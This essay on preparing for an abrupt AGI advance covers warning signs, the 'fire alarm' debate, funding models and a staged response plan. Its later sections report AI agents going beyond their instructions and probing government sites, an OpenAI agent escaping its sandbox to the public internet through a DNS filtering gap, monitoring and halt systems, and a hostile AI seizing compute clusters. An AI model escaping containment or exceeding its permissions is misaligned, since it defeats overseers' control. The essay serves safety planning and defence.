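Gains on tasks where LLMs had stalled are the most convincing technical sign, but probably the last to appear. They can also mislead, because, as Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. The program Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion in 1997 mainly showed that a machine could play chess without general methods. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success at the board game Go more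 seriously because its methods were less specialised. Watchers should therefore check whether the same system also improves on tasks its builders did not have in mind.

Money and staff are easy to track but are weak evidence of a jump. A plateau would lead many people to look for alternatives even without a breakthrough, and a team that needs only ten chips may never raise much money. Who moves is more informative. If several experts join the same small laboratory after seeing its unpublished results, they may know something outsiders don't. Secrecy is also ambiguous, except when a group that used to publish everything stops publishing but continues to hire.

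How much should a planner believe one of these signs? By the Lindy formula, a stall under way at the end of 2031 has about a 7% chance of ending within a year through an advance as large as the transformer. With a 35% chance that such an advance overtakes people within two years, the chance that an abrupt jump starts in a given year is about 2%. Suppose each sign appears in 80% of the years when a jump is starting and in 20% of other years. If k independent signs appear,

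chance of a jump = (0.02 × 0.8ᵏ) / (0.02 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.98 × 0.2ᵏ)

One sign raises the chance to 8%, two raise it to 25% and three raise it to 57%. The signs are only partly independent, because a fashionable start-up attracts staff and money and becomes secretive at the same time. Watchers should therefore count those two signs as one.

At these rates, one of the five signs would appear in an ordinary year, on average. A single sign therefore justifies a two-week check by a few people, and two technical signs justify an emergency meeting. Large sums should be released only after a second team has repeated the result.

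### Whether people would agree on an alarm

Even good evidence may not produce agreement. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, only evidence that people can dispute until the end.

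He adds that even inventors often fail to see their own success coming, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before success as it does fifty years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

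Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. A reader of his essay compares the forecasting problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a forecaster can reason correctly and still give no warning.

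The record since then mostly supports him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has achieved them without wide agreement that AGI was near.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replies that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a later version of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people with calm companions still stayed in the room. She thinks societies usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Her examples are climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons, which people took seriously without any single moment of agreement.

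Events in 2026 fit Grace's account of gradual concern, since concern had spread widely but was not unanimous. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown after several incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. President Trump responded that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

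But gradual persuasion needs time, and a late jump allows two years at most. Years of missed forecasts would also make people more afraid of looking foolish. *New article from Oren Etzioni* raises the same timing problem with a proposal by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni to watch for "canaries", early signs that AGI is approaching. If AGI follows soon after the canaries, people have to start worrying before they see any.

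Institutions can partly avoid the problem by agreeing on a response instead of a forecast. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay notes that people react to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggests training people to respond to a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI. A funder, a regulator and a few laboratories could sign an agreement that specifies the advance and the first steps they would take after it. They would need no one else's agreement, and none of them would have to say that AGI was near.

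### What a warning is worth

Cook and Corlouer estimated the value of a warning with their model of how fast to spend a fund. The model's measure of success is roughly the chance that AGI goes well. Compared with no warning, this measure is 36% higher if a funder can spend 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI, and 56% higher if it can spend 20% over the last year. A 36% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 27%. In both cases the funder spends at a rate of a fifth of its money per year, so the longer warning helps more because the funder can keep up that rate for twice as long.

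For the warning period, Cook and Corlouer assume that

research gained per year = (annual spending)^0.05 × (existing research)^0.3

Ten times as much spending then buys only 12% more research. Doubling the existing research makes the final work 23% more productive, an effect that would otherwise take 64 times as much spending. In the model, the possibility of a warning makes it best to spend faster before the warning comes. The result therefore supports early research at least as strongly as holding cash.

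The model also assumes that spending produces research and influence immediately, without months of hiring, and that the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and never hears a false alarm. Cook and Corlouer doubted parts of this. They set the usable share at 10% because a funder might distrust the alarm, own assets it couldn't sell quickly or be unable to make payments in time. They also expected only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading laboratory, to have the access they would need. If outsiders don't know who is building the AGI, the money may not buy any useful work.

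Some conditions would improve in an emergency. People would know what the dangerous system looked like, and they could carry out a plan they had already refined. Large companies can also reassign staff faster than funders can recruit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety work. That is about a sixth of the technical safety staff counted worldwide in 2025.

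The 36% and 56% figures deserve little weight as forecasts, since Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of the inputs. Even with better inputs, though, time and earlier research should still matter more in the last months than the size of the budget.

### A plan for three lengths of warning

The plan below is an illustration based on these sources. It releases the reserve at Cook and Corlouer's pace of 20% a year and assumes that each round of experiments takes three weeks: two for training, as Byrnes expects for the new paradigm, and one for analysis.

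| | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to call | The builder, officials who can order a halt, about 20 researchers vetted in advance | Also other alignment researchers, neuroscientists and a second team to check results | Also legislators, foreign governments and new recruits |
| Reserve to release | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Successive rounds of experiments | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| What must already exist | Isolated computers, tests of learning speed, a halt procedure, signed contracts | Also candidate reward functions and small systems to try them on | Also a training course and draft emergency rules |
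| Questions to answer first | Is the result real? Can the builder stop the system? Who else has the method? | Which safety methods still work on it? | What reward would make a safe version? |

Nobody will know at the start which column applies. The responders should begin with the first column and add the others as time allows, because its questions need to be answered first in every case. For example, there is no point in comparing reward functions if the builder can't stop the system.

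With a $1 billion reserve, the three-month plan would release $50 million. Most of that would have to go through contracts signed during the plateau, such as agreements with universities to lend staff, because a new grant programme would barely have chosen its first recipients after three months.

Four rounds of experiments leave no time to design tests, so all of them, including those of learning speed, have to be ready beforehand.

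The isolated environments need testing too. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it reached the public internet through a gap in domain-name filtering, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this was impossible. A team of skilled attackers should therefore spend part of each quiet year trying to escape from the computers reserved for an emergency.

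The plan also needs a rule for ending a halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The same condition would suit a new paradigm, provided the responders recheck old claims instead of copying them from an LLM's safety documentation.

A yearly drill could use real but harmless results, such as a new learning method from a university. If the responders need six weeks to assemble a team and repeat the experiment, the three-month plan won't work. Even a false alarm would then produce a list of problems to fix.

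### Spending a head start on testing

A laboratory that finds the method first could stop improving it and use its lead to test for danger. Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and a group far ahead of everyone else, and would gain months at best. Leads among LLM developers are already short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

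Keeping the method secret also prevents most alignment researchers from studying the system, but Byrnes expects the jump to become much sharper if word gets out about how the method works. Suppose a laboratory has a six-month lead and a 10% chance of a leak each month. On average it gets about four months before the method leaks or the lead runs out. If calling in outsiders raises the monthly risk to 20%, it gets about three. The laboratory would lose time for about two rounds of experiments, but the outsiders could easily make up for that by spotting one serious mistake. It therefore looks sensible to invite 20 vetted people, but not to make a public appeal.

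OpenAI has shown that a large developer can stop work on its most capable models. After the September escape it halted the training run, and it later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for those models. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards under which frontier models are trained without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails.

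OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI then adopted. Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This is a working example of an agreed response, since staff don't have to prove the danger is real before they act.

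The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic saw no need to slow down at the time. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. These pauses show that companies will accept delays of weeks, but none of them tested whether a company would accept a six-month delay while a rival was catching up.

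A small builder could stop more easily, because ten chips in one room are easy to switch off and a team without customers loses no revenue by waiting. But it would probably have no monitoring staff, and no outsiders who knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI's monitors also rely partly on written reasoning, which a new kind of system might not produce. If the team has already published its method, switching off its own chips won't stop the thousands of other people who can use it.

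Funders could make it easier for such a team to come forward by offering secure computers, experienced testers and a year's pay for everyone involved. At $1 million a person, a team of 30 would cost $30 million, less than the three-month plan would release from a $1 billion reserve. The money should depend on a successful repeat of the result, to discourage struggling start-ups from falsely claiming to have found AGI.

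If nobody can identify the builder, the responders cannot contact it or halt its work. They can still warn the owners of large computing clusters to secure their chips, which a hostile AI might otherwise take over. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up such opportunities before a hostile one does. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because a much more capable system would find opportunities that weaker ones had missed. Most of the useful preparation for an unknown builder therefore has to happen before the first sign appears.
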